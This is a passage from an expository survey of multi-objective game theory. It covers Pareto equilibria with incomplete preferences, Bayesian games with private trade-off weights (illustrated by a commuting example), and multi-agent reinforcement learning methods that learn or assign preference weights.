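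*Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (Bade, 2005) extends Shapley's theorem to such players. A strategy profile is an equilibrium of their game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of at least one of the games we get by filling the gaps in their preferences. In the commuting game, we can fill each commuter's gaps without ties in three ways, which gives nine games, one for each cell of the earlier table.

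There may be endlessly many ways to fill the gaps in a player's preferences. Bade shows that it is enough to consider weighted sums of utilities if the preferences have a concave vector representation. This is a list of concave utility functions such that the player prefers one option to another when it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. A function is concave if a blend of two options is worth at least the same blend of their utilities. Bade's proof uses concavity where Shapley's uses mixing.

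Bade's applications are to firms that want both profits and sales. Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, analyse a simple case. Two firms choose quantities s₁ and s₂, the price is 2 − s₁ − s₂, and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm 1's profit is

s₁ × (1 − s₁ − s₂),

which is highest at s₁ = (1 − s₂)/2. Producing more than this raises sales but lowers profit, until profit reaches zero at s₁ = 1 − s₂. The firm doesn't want extra sales at a loss, so its undominated choices are the quantities between these two limits. The same is true of Firm 2. The Pareto equilibria therefore fill a triangle with corners at (⅓, ⅓), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Firms that care only about profit would be at (⅓, ⅓).

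Weighted sums can miss equilibria when players can't mix and nothing else provides the concavity the theorem needs. For the earlier player choosing between (9, 1), (5, 4) and (2, 8), neither of the other options dominates (5, 4), yet no weighted sum ranks it first. The theorem holds again if the player can mix, but only because a mixture of the other two options, averaging (5, 5), then dominates (5, 4).

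Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, object to this remedy because it discards equilibria of the original game. They instead score each of a player's options by comparing it with the player's choice at the equilibrium being tested. The simplest score is 1 for a better option, 0 for an equally good one and −1 for a worse or incomparable one. Every equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium under such scores, with or without concavity.

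That score only restates the definition, so it doesn't help find an equilibrium. Other non-linear scores are more useful. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues use one to find all the equilibria of a market with two firms, whose owners want profit and whose managers want revenue. At least one of these equilibria can't be found with weighted sums.

### Games with several stages

In a Markov game, players repeatedly choose actions and receive payoffs, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and everyone's actions. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* gives the example of traffic lights at two neighbouring crossings. Each controller has to balance the number of cars it lets through against fairness between its queues, and cars that leave one crossing join the queues at the other.

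The paper proves that every finite Markov game with vector payoffs has a Pareto equilibrium, and that strictly positive weights again find all of them. Shapley's proof doesn't carry over directly, because a player's average payoff is no longer linear in the probabilities the player chooses. Suppose a player first continues with probability p or stops, and after continuing goes left with probability q or right. If the three endings give the vectors S, L and R, the average payoff is

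(1 − p)S + pqL + p(1 − q)R.

Because p multiplies q, a plan halfway between two others need not have a payoff halfway between theirs.

The solution is to describe a plan by how often it leads to each action in each state. In the example, these frequencies are 1 − p, pq and p(1 − q). They can be any three nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and the average payoff is linear in them. In a longer game, the frequencies must also satisfy linear equations, because the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of arriving there. The reachable payoffs therefore form a polygon, or the equivalent shape in more dimensions, and we can search for a supporting line as before.

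The weights on the objectives affect what the players want but not how the game works, so a system can learn the game before anyone chooses the weights. This would help traffic controllers that need to balance objectives one way at rush hour and another way at night. The paper's algorithm first explores the states where its estimates are least certain, then computes a Nash equilibrium for any weights a user requests. With enough exploration, its results are very likely to be close to weak equilibria for all possible weights at once, assuming a solver can find exact equilibria of the learned game.

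In four simulated environments, some weights made hard-to-find states important to reach. The algorithm reached these states in 30% to 48% of its training episodes, while methods without this kind of exploration reached them in fewer than 0.05%.

Equilibria also exist in some games where players take turns and have incomplete preferences over sequences of events, such as visiting the kitchen and then the living room. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, prove this for two-player games without chance. They work with the incomplete preferences directly because they consider the conditions required by Bade's method for completing preferences too restrictive.

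### How much the concept leaves open

In the commuting game, all four combinations of taxi and train are Pareto equilibria. For X, a taxi costs more than the train but takes less time, whatever Y does. If Y takes a taxi with probability q, X's average payoff from a taxi is (−20 + 10q, −10), so the taxi still costs at least 5 more than the train on average and is 20 minutes faster. Every pair of mixed strategies is therefore also a Pareto equilibrium, so the concept does not rule out any strategies in this game.

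The (Im)balancing act game gives the same result. Its two objectives add up to 4 in every cell, so no vector or average of vectors dominates another, and every pair of strategies is a Pareto equilibrium. But if Player 1's utility is the sum of the squared components of the average vector and Player 2's is their product, the game has no Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by changing strategy.

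Shapley's theorem allows this because it guarantees only that *some* positive weights support each Pareto equilibrium. In the (Im)balancing act game, equal weights support every Pareto equilibrium, since a player with equal weights is indifferent between all outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover players whose utility isn't a weighted sum.

Conversely, if utility strictly rises with each objective, every Nash equilibrium under SER is a Pareto equilibrium, because moving to a dominating average would raise the player's utility. This can fail under ESR. The 2025 paper on Markov games describes a player with the utility function √x + √y who can choose (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) or (1, 0). Under ESR, the player's best choice is (0.4, 0.4), which has a utility of about 1.26, while the others have a utility of 1. But tossing a coin between the other two gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4,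 0.4).

The paper counts this against ESR. For someone who plays only once, it seems a better argument against judging by averages, since the coin toss would leave them with nothing on one objective.

Rigby pointed out that the set of Pareto equilibria need not cover most of the possible strategies, even in games with few actions. For example, if one of a player's actions is better on every objective whatever the other players do, that player takes it in every Pareto equilibrium. The set is large in the commuting game because a commuter always makes a real sacrifice, whichever action they choose.

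### Undecided players and uninformed analysts

*Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences* (Gerasimou, 2018) gives two interpretations of gaps in a player's preferences. The player may be unable to decide between some outcomes, or may have complete preferences that the analyst doesn't know.

If the analyst is the only one who doesn't know the players' trade-offs, the set of Pareto equilibria is a list of candidates. At least if the players use weighted sums, the list includes an equilibrium that they have good reason to keep to. More information about their weights will shorten the list.

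If the players themselves are undecided, it is less clear why they would keep to any of the equilibria. Kokkala and colleagues argue that someone who can't say whether their present strategy is better than another has no clear incentive to keep it. For example, an undecided commuter who took the train today has no reason either to switch or to take it again tomorrow.

This objection has less force if the player is an organisation, as in Roemer's (2005) interpretation of the concept in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*. Suppose that a firm's finance department judges every plan by profit, its sales department judges every plan by sales, and either can veto a change. The firm will keep its present plan unless another would help one department without hurting the other. This is the condition for a Pareto equilibrium, and it gives the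 firm a reason to keep its plan even though it has no overall ranking of its options. Roemer also compares Pareto equilibrium with a concept in which the factions inside each player bargain.

### Using partial information

An analyst who can't find a commuter's exact weights may still know a range for them. Suppose a minute is worth between 0.50 and 0.70 to each commuter. A commuter should do what the other does whenever a minute is worth between 0.25 and 0.75, so only two of the four pure outcomes remain, the one where both take a taxi and the one where both take the train. The analyst only needs to check the two ends of the range, because an option that has the higher weighted sum at both ends also has it everywhere in between.

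Kokkala and colleagues use ranges of weights in this way, but they give up equilibrium, which requires players to anticipate correctly what the others will do. Players know only which strategies the others might use, and assign no probabilities to them. A player rejects a strategy if some other strategy would give a better outcome against everything the others might do. The others reason in the same way, so each round of rejections may lead to more. In a finite game, the strategies that survive are called rationalizable. Each player always has at least one, and new information about preferences can remove some but never add any.

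For the two firms that want profits and sales, every quantity from 0 to 1 is rationalizable. Each firm might produce 1 because it expects the other to produce nothing. If both did so, the price would be 0 and each would lose 1, so this outcome is rationalizable but isn't a Pareto equilibrium. If the analyst learns that both firms value a unit of profit at least twice as much as a unit of sales, the range shrinks to quantities from 1/6 to 2/3.

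Rationalizability can keep strategies that no player with complete preferences would use. This game, adapted from an example by Kokkala and colleagues, shows Player 1's payoff vectors:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (5, 1) | (6, 1) |
| **Player 1: middle** | (1, 6) | (1, 5) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |

Top dominates bottom if Player 2 chooses left, and middle dominates it if Player 2 chooses right. Neither dominates it in both cases, so bottom can't be ruled out if Player 2 might choose either. Now suppose Player 1 has a complete ranking that respects dominance. If (1, 6) is at least as good as (4, 1), then middle is at least as good as bottom against left and better against right. If (4, 1) is better than (1, 6), the ranking must be (6, 1), (4, 1), (1, 6), (1, 4), and top is better than bottom in both cases. Either way, Player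 1 has no reason to choose bottom. An analyst who knows that Player 1 has such a ranking, but not which one, can therefore rule out bottom, though a player who hasn't settled on a ranking might still choose it.

*Solving zero-sum multi-objective games with a-priori secondary criteria* (Harel, Eisenstadt-Matalon and Moshaiov, 2023) starts from a set of rationalizable strategies and uses the players' partial preferences to choose among them.

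### Eliminating strategies

Gerasimou looks for ways to select among Pareto equilibria without any information about weights. One strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff vector is at least as good on every objective whatever the others do, and better on some objective in at least one case. Removing all such dominated strategies, and repeating this until none are left, may leave a small part of the game. In Gerasimou's example, it leaves a single cell:

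| | Player 2: left | Player 2: centre | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 1: (2, 2); 2: (2, 2) | 1: (3, 2); 2: (2, 1) | 1: (4, 4); 2: (1, 1) |
| **Player 1: middle** | 1: (2, 1); 2: (3, 2) | 1: (2, 2); 2: (2, 2) | 1: (4, 4); 2: (5, 5) |
| **Player 1: down** | 1: (1, 1); 2: (4, 4) | 1: (5, 5); 2: (4, 4) | 1: (3, 3); 2: (3, 3) |

Up weakly dominates middle, and left weakly dominates centre. Once middle and centre are removed, up dominates down and left dominates right, so only up and left remain. Gerasimou proves that if each player's remaining choices lead to equal or incomparable payoffs whatever the others do, then all the remaining outcomes are Pareto equilibria.

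The selected equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one. Middle–right and down–centre are also Pareto equilibria in this game, and both give each player more of both objectives than up–left does. Elimination can also fail to remove any actions, as in the commuting game, where neither action dominates the other.

A broader elimination rule would remove a strategy if another one is sometimes better and never worse, treating incomparable payoff vectors as ties. Gerasimou gives an example of a game with two pure Pareto equilibria. This rule eliminates both and selects an outcome from which one player would want to deviate.

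### Protection against the worst case

Bade describes the extended equilibrium as "a natural way of extending the standard notion of Nash equilibrium". Hamel and Löhne reply that it isn't the only natural way, because it lacks two useful properties of ordinary zero-sum games. In those games, players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, and each equilibrium strategy maximizes the payoff its player is guaranteed whatever the opponent does.

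One of their examples shows both failures. The vectors are what Player 1 pays to Player 2, in two different goods:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Top–left is a Pareto equilibrium. So is the pair of mixed strategies in which Player 1 plays top a quarter of the time and Player 2 plays left three quarters of the time. But combining Player 1's strategy from the first equilibrium with Player 2's from the second doesn't give an equilibrium. The average payoff is then (¾, 0), and Player 2 could get (1, 0) by always playing left.

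Bottom–left is also a Pareto equilibrium, but bottom is a careless choice for Player 1 because it lets Player 2 collect (0, 1), (1, 0) or any mixture of the two. If Player 1 tosses a fair coin between the rows, the average payment is (½, ½) against left and (½, 0) against right. Player 2 can then get at most (½, ½) on average, which was also possible against bottom. The coin toss therefore removes some of the possibilities that are bad for Player 1 without adding new ones.

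Hamel and Löhne base their theory on this. They assign each of Player 1's strategies the set of all average payments that Player 2 could bring about, together with every smaller payment. Player 1 should reject a strategy if its set strictly contains another strategy's set. Player 2 does the reverse. They prove that every zero-sum game with vector payoffs has a pair of strategies that neither player should reject and that is also a Pareto equilibrium. In the example, top–left is such a pair.

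The test makes sense when the opponent gains from every loss the player suffers, as in Rigby's battle. It fits the commuting game less well, since Y isn't trying to make X late or poor. It can also be as permissive as Pareto equilibrium. In the example, Player 1's only unsafe strategy is to play bottom every time.

### When the players could all do better

A Pareto equilibrium is different from an outcome that is Pareto optimal for the group. In a Pareto equilibrium, no player can get a dominating vector by changing only their own strategy. Group optimality also depends on what the players could get by changing strategies together. If they all receive the same vector, an outcome is optimal for the group only if no combination of strategies gives a vector that dominates it.

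We can write the prisoner's dilemma with shared payoff vectors and let each player value only their own entry. Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium and gives (−2, −2), although mutual cooperation would give (−1, −1), which is better on both objectives.

Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, found a similar conflict in a game where both players care about both objectives. Both receive these vectors:

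| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **Player 1: R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

They gave the players utilities of the form xʷ × y¹⁻ʷ under SER and searched a grid of strategies for about 10,000 pairs of weights. For some pairs, none of the Nash equilibria they found was Pareto optimal for the group. When the utilities were weighted sums instead, at least one equilibrium was always Pareto optimal. This result depends on their game and doesn't hold for weighted sums in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's utility is a weighted sum with zero weight on the other's payoff, and the only equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

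Mannion and Rădulescu left a proof for future work, but we can check one case by hand. Suppose Player 1 cares only about the first objective, and Player 2's utility is x^0.42 × y^0.58. If the players choose L with probabilities p and q, the average vector is

(1 + q + pq, 3 − p − 2q + pq).

Player 2's best reply is to play L between 5% and 55% of the time, depending on p. Since q is therefore above zero, Player 1 maximizes the first objective by always playing L, and Player 2's best reply to that is q = 0.55. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and its average payoff vector is (2.1, 1.45). If Player 1 played L 85% of the time and Player 2 played it 60% of the time, they would get slightly more on both objectives, (2.11, 1.46), but each player would then do better by changing strategy.

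An analyst who searched only the group's Pareto optimal outcomes would find no stable outcome in this case. Mannion and Rădulescu conclude that analysts should start from the players' utility functions. The equilibrium at (2.1, 1.45) is a Pareto equilibrium, so their result is not evidence against that concept.

Simulated players also learned the game. When Player 1 cared only about the first objective and Player 2 only about the second, one of the Nash equilibria was the group's best outcome for Player 2, (1, 3), but none of the 100 runs ended there. About a third ended at (1, 2), which is a weak equilibrium but not a Pareto equilibrium. Player 1 could have switched to R and raised the second objective from 2 to 3 without lowering the first, but gave the second objective no weight.

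## When players do not know each other's trade-offs

Two commuters may each know exactly what a minute is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Each can compare any two outcomes for themselves, so they don't need Pareto equilibrium, which ignores weights. Their only difficulty is predicting what the other will do.

### Weights as private types

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed the standard way to model this uncertainty. His method adds an opening move in which each player randomly receives a type that only they can see. Everyone knows the distribution the types are drawn from. In a multi-objective game, a player's type can be their weights or their whole utility function. Game theorists call the result a Bayesian game.

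*Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) applies the method to players who take part in several games at once and have private weights for how much each game counts. They choose a separate action in each game, whereas in a multi-objective game one action affects all the objectives.

A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns an action to every type the player might have. X knows X's own weight, but Y doesn't, so Y has to respond to what X would do at each possible weight. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as possible on average. For every player i, all weights wᵢ and every alternative action a,

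E[uᵢ(sᵢ(wᵢ), s₋ᵢ(w₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(w₋ᵢ))].

Here −i stands for the other players, uᵢ is player i's utility given the weights wᵢ, and the expectation is over the other players' weights.

The formula averages utilities, as ESR does, and SER gives the same result when the utilities are weighted sums. Players with other utility functions who judge a month's average payoff vector would also need to know whether they will face one opponent all month or a new one every day, because the different types average out within the month only if the opponents change.

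If there are finitely many types and actions, the Bayesian game is a finite game, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. However, *Pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games with multidimensional vector Types* (2023) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite game is as hard as any problem in the complexity class PPAD, and often takes too long in practice.

### The commuting game with private weights

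Suppose each commuter's weight on cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. If Y takes a taxi with probability q, a taxi is worth −10 − 10w(1 − q) to X on average, and the train is worth −30 + 25w. X should take a taxi if

w < 20 / (35 − 10q).

X's best strategy is therefore a cutoff, with a taxi below it and the train above it. If Y also uses a cutoff c, then q = c, because the weights are uniform. In a symmetric equilibrium both cutoffs are the same, so

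c = 20 / (35 − 10c), or 2c² − 7c + 4 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is c = (7 − √17)/4, or about 0.719.

There is no other equilibrium. Commuters with weights below 4/7 still always take a taxi, and those with weights above 0.8 always take the train. So q must be between 4/7 and 0.8, which puts the best cutoff between 0.683 and 0.741. The other commuter can work this out too, which narrows the range to between 0.710 and 0.725. Further rounds of the same reasoning converge to 0.719.

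Two commuters with weights between these limits had more than one equilibrium when each knew the other's weight. When the weights are private, each commuter's own weight determines whether they take a taxi, so neither needs to choose at random. To Y, however, X appears to take a taxi at random 72% of the time.

This certainty comes at a price, because the commuters travel separately more often:

| Outcome | Known weights | Private weights |
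|---|---|---|
| Both take a taxi | 58.8% | 51.7% |
| Both take the train | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| One takes a taxi, the other the train | 22.9% | 40.4% |
| More than one equilibrium | 5.2% | none |

For example, if X's weight is 0.65 and Y's is 0.75, X takes a taxi alone and gets a utility of −16.5, while Y takes the train and gets −11.25. Both would have preferred to share a taxi, which gives each a utility of −10.

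If they travel again the next day, X knows from the first trip that Y's weight is above 0.719, and Y knows that X's is below it. If they think only about this second trip, the new equilibrium cutoffs are about 0.587 for X and 0.745 for Y, so they now travel together, but by train rather than in a shared taxi.

The result depends on the distribution of weights. If both players' weights are uniform between 0.6 and 0.8, the game has one equilibrium in which every type takes a taxi and another in which every type takes the train. Private weights therefore don't always rule out multiple equilibria.

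The commuters don't have to agree about the distribution either. Suppose Y wrongly thinks that X's weight is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and X knows that Y thinks this. Y then considers X less likely to take a taxi too, so Y's cutoff falls to about 0.645. X anticipates this, so X's cutoff falls to about 0.701.

*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) explains how such disagreement affects the definition of equilibrium. When players share a distribution, many authors ignore types with probability zero, such as a commuter exactly at the cutoff. Without a shared distribution, the players have no common standard for which types to ignore, so the paper requires every type to play a best response.

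### A theorem that rules out too much

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, study learning agents that each maximise a weighted sum of objectives. Their first theorem covers agents that can't observe each other's weights and know only that these are independent and uniformly distributed over all nonnegative weights that add up to 1. According to the theorem, Bayesian Nash equilibrium is then "inapplicable" because the agents' expected utilities are undefined.

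With two objectives, these are exactly the assumptions of the commuting example, which has an equilibrium. The example therefore refutes the theorem.

The proof is right that a player who learns nothing about the others' weights should go on believing that they are uniformly distributed. It is also right that the others' strategies are not measurable with respect to the player's own information, but this does not prevent the player from averaging over them, contrary to the proof. If they were measurable in this way, the player could work out the others' actions from the player's own type, which nobody can do in a game with private information. For averaging, it is enough that each opponent's action is a measurable function of that opponent's *own* type, and the definition of a strategy in the same appendix already requires this.

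X did this when working out the cutoff in the commuting game, by averaging over Y's possible weights.

The first theorem also conflicts with the third, which states that an equilibrium exists when each agent's weights are a continuous function of its private observation. If each commuter privately observes a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it as their weight on cost, the third theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, which the first theorem rules out.

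Economists had a much more general existence result forty years earlier. In *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, Milgrom and Weber (1985) prove that an equilibrium exists in games with finitely many actions, bounded payoffs and independently drawn types, however many types there are. Games with private, uniformly distributed weights easily meet these conditions.

Li and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists if all the agents can see each other's weights. This shows that seeing the weights is sufficient under their assumptions. It doesn't support the suggestion, in the paper's abstract and conclusion, that seeing them is necessary. Players do need some belief about what the others will do, and a commuter who had no idea how weights were distributed couldn't calculate the cutoff. But Harsanyi's method requires only a belief about the distribution, and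 the theorem's assumptions supply one.

Even when an equilibrium exists, learning agents may not find it, and extra information during training may help them.

### Training with everyone's weights

Li and colleagues' main method is designed for agents whose weights depend on what they observe, like a traveller who cares more about punctuality when short of time. Each agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates the resulting payoff vector. During training, the critics receive every agent's observations, actions and weights. They use an attention layer, a component that learns how strongly each agent affects each of the others. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each agent's policy chooses actions using only that agent's observation.

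The researchers compared this method with several others in nine simulated environments, with ten training runs each. The attention method gave the agents the highest average utility in all nine. In an environment where drones try to catch a moving target, the average was 528, compared with 256 for agents that could see everyone's weights while acting and 161 for agents that used only their own observations and weights, even in training. In another, where drones surround a fixed target, the averages were 616, 436 and 226, in the same order.

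The agents that used only their own weights did poorly, which Li and colleagues take as support for the first theorem. But the weights in these experiments depended on the agents' observations, and by the third theorem an equilibrium exists in that case. The attention method also did best even though its agents did not see each other's weights when they acted, so the gain came from training.

A high average utility isn't evidence of an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has a higher average utility than mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium. A direct test would hold the other agents' policies fixed, retrain one agent and measure how much it gained.

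### When a commuter has a reason to lie

If X and Y could talk before travelling, the commuters with weights of 0.65 and 0.75 could agree to share a taxi, but each would have to believe the other.

A commuter who takes a taxi is better off if the other does too, and one who takes the train is unaffected by the other's choice. So neither commuter loses by persuading the other to take a taxi, which they can do by claiming a low weight on cost. Suppose only X speaks, and Y believes whatever X says. If X's weight is 0.73 and X says nothing, X takes the train, which is worth −11.75 to X. If X instead claims a weight of 0.5, Y will take a taxi whenever Y's weight is below 0.8. A taxi is then worth −11.46 to X on average, so X does better by lying.

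This lie can benefit Y as well. If Y's weight is 0.75, Y would have taken the train without the lie, and now shares a taxi. But a commuter with a weight of 0.9 could make the same claim without losing anything and then take the train, leaving Y to pay for a taxi alone. Y therefore has good reason not to believe X.

The incentive to lie is stronger when a statement affects who pays. Suppose X always takes a taxi, and wants to offer Y a share of the fare low enough to tempt Y off the train. A commuter with weight w is willing to pay up to

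20/w − 15.

If Y's weight is 0.85, the most Y would pay is 8.53. If X charges the maximum for whatever weight Y reports, Y can claim a weight of 0.95 and pay only 6.05. X still gains from having company, so the lie doesn't put the shared ride at risk.

X can avoid the problem by making an offer that doesn't depend on what Y says. If X knows only that Y's weight is uniform between 0.8 and 1, the probability that Y will agree to pay t is 100/(15 + t) − 4 for any t from 5 to 10. X's expected saving, t times this probability, is highest at t = 5. At that price Y pays the same as for the train and arrives 20 minutes sooner, so Y is willing to accept whatever the weight is. Because Y's weight of 0.85 is private, Y pays 3.53 less than the most X could have charged if X had known it.

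### Committing to an action

Players can also communicate through binding commitments. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) simulates pairs of players who don't know each other's utility functions. The players take turns as leader and follower. The leader commits to an action or reveals its action probabilities, and the follower responds. The leader never reports weights, so the experiments don't test whether players would lie about them.

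Both players receive the same payoff vector and judge average vectors, as in SER. As in the (Im)balancing act game, Player 1's utility is the sum of squares and Player 2's is the product. The researchers ran each of five games 100 times, for 5,000 rounds each. One of the games was:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

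The game has two pure equilibria. Either both players choose L, with utilities of 17 and 4, or both choose M, with utilities of 13 and 6. Without communication, the players mostly settled on M. When players could commit as leaders and use a separate strategy as followers, they often fell into the kind of cycle described earlier, in which each leader chose the equilibrium it preferred.

Player 1 couldn't have done the same by stating preferences. Whether Player 2 plays L or M, matching that action gives Player 1 a payoff vector that dominates the alternative, so Player 2 can predict Player 1's reply without knowing Player 1's trade-offs. To get the preferred equilibrium, Player 1 must convince Player 2 that Player 1 has already decided on L, which a commitment does.

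Ropke and colleagues also tested versions in which each player had to use the same strategy whether leading or following. Players learned moderately faster in these versions when the game had an equilibrium.

Commitment can be a disadvantage when the players' interests conflict. In the (Im)balancing act game, Player 2 wants the vector (2, 2), which gives Player 2 a utility of 4. If Player 2 commits to M, Player 1 replies with L or R, and Player 2 gets 3. Any other commitment leaves Player 2 with 0. In one experiment, self-interested leaders could choose whether to communicate. In the two games with no equilibrium, including the (Im)balancing act game, Player 1 eventually chose to communicate about 80% of the time and Player 2 about 20%. Ropke and colleagues suggest that Player 1 benefited early on, while Player 2 was still learning the best replies.

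### Weights that a designer chooses

The weights so far have described what a player wants, but the designer of a team of learning agents can instead choose weights that make the agents work well together. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars at a crossing without signals. If both put most weight on speed, they may crash, and if both put most weight on safety, they may both wait. It would be better for one to favour speed and the other safety.

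Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents that each choose a number. The team does best if the first agent averages ½ and the second −½. Each agent maximises the team's payoff plus a weighted sum of two objectives of its own, which reward numbers close to 1 and close to −1. The weights determine the equilibrium and the team's average payoff:

| Weights on the two objectives | Equilibrium averages | Team payoff |
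|---|---|---|
| Both agents (½, ½), the best shared weights | ¼ and −¼ | −1.5625 |
| First agent (¾, ¼), second agent (¼, ¾) | ½ and −½ | −1.5 |
| The same weights swapped | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |

The best possible payoff is −1.5 because the agents' choices include some random variation. Giving the agents different weights can achieve this payoff, but if those weights are assigned to the wrong agents, the result is worse than with equal weights.

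In this example, the agents would also reach −1.5 if they had no individual objectives and simply maximised the team's payoff, so the different weights only undo a distortion that the individual objectives create. Individual objectives can still help because a team's reward is often rare, such as a point for winning a battle, and agents learn faster with more frequent feedback.

In Wang and colleagues' method, each agent has a planner that chooses its weights based on what the agent observes. The planner learns from the team's results and gets a bonus when the agents' weights differ. The researchers compared it with three standard methods that gave every agent equal weights, using three training runs for each. These are the success rates:

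| Task | Learned weights | Best method with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | 100% | 80% |
| Four predators catch two prey | 96% | 91% |
| Four drones catch a target | 94% | 87% |
| StarCraft battle, 3 units | 97% | 97% |
| StarCraft battle, 5 units | 100% | 97% |
| StarCraft battle, 8 units | 87% | 80% |

The benefit is clearest in the landmark task, where one agent learned to favour the first landmark and the other the second, so they didn't crowd around the same one. In the other tasks, the improvement is no larger than the standard deviation between runs of the best equal-weight method. On the landmark task, a small bonus for variety sped up early learning, but a larger one slowed it down.

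Wang and colleagues also tested a related method on simulated traffic at a crossing. Cars from the north and east started with a weight of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on safety, and cars from the south and west started with the reverse. The method adjusted these weights during training. When it also kept the two groups' weights well apart, 23.3% of cars crashed, compared with 32.1% under a standard method, but 1,192 cars completed their trips per hour, compared with 1,674. About 68% of cars completed their trips under both methods, so the separate weights made the traffic safer but slower. Without the separation, the method did about as well as the standard one.

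In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) keep the team's goal separate from the agents' weights. A user fixes the team's weights on two objectives, completing the task and saving energy. Each agent starts with roughly the same weights, but its weights can change. The algorithm updates the agents' behaviour using their individual weights, measures the results by the team's weights, and adjusts the individual weights in the direction that would have improved those results.

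Xia and Herrmann compared the full method with an otherwise identical version with fixed individual weights. They scored both by hypervolume, the amount of the space of possible results that the learned policies match or dominate. Letting the weights change with the situation improved this score by 1.6% on a task where three agents cover three landmarks, and by 0.4% to 0.8% on three other tasks. The benefit is uncertain because each task had only three runs and the standard deviations were about as large as the gains. Most of the advantage over other methods came from a different feature, which estimates how much each agent's action contributed to each objective.

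A designer may not be able to list the objectives at all. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give each agent its own evaluator, which can be a person or an automated rule. The evaluator compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the one in which its agent contributed more to the team. The method learns a reward function for each agent from these comparisons, then combines the functions into one for the team. In benchmark tasks and a simulated phone factory, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

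The theory behind this method starts from a procedure that changes an agent's policy whenever that agent's evaluator prefers the result, and stops when no evaluator prefers another change. Any stopping point is a Nash equilibrium by the evaluators' standards. Mu and colleagues assume that the evaluators' judgements reflect a common goal. If the evaluators judged by unrelated goals, the procedure might cycle forever, like play in Milchtaich's congestion game.
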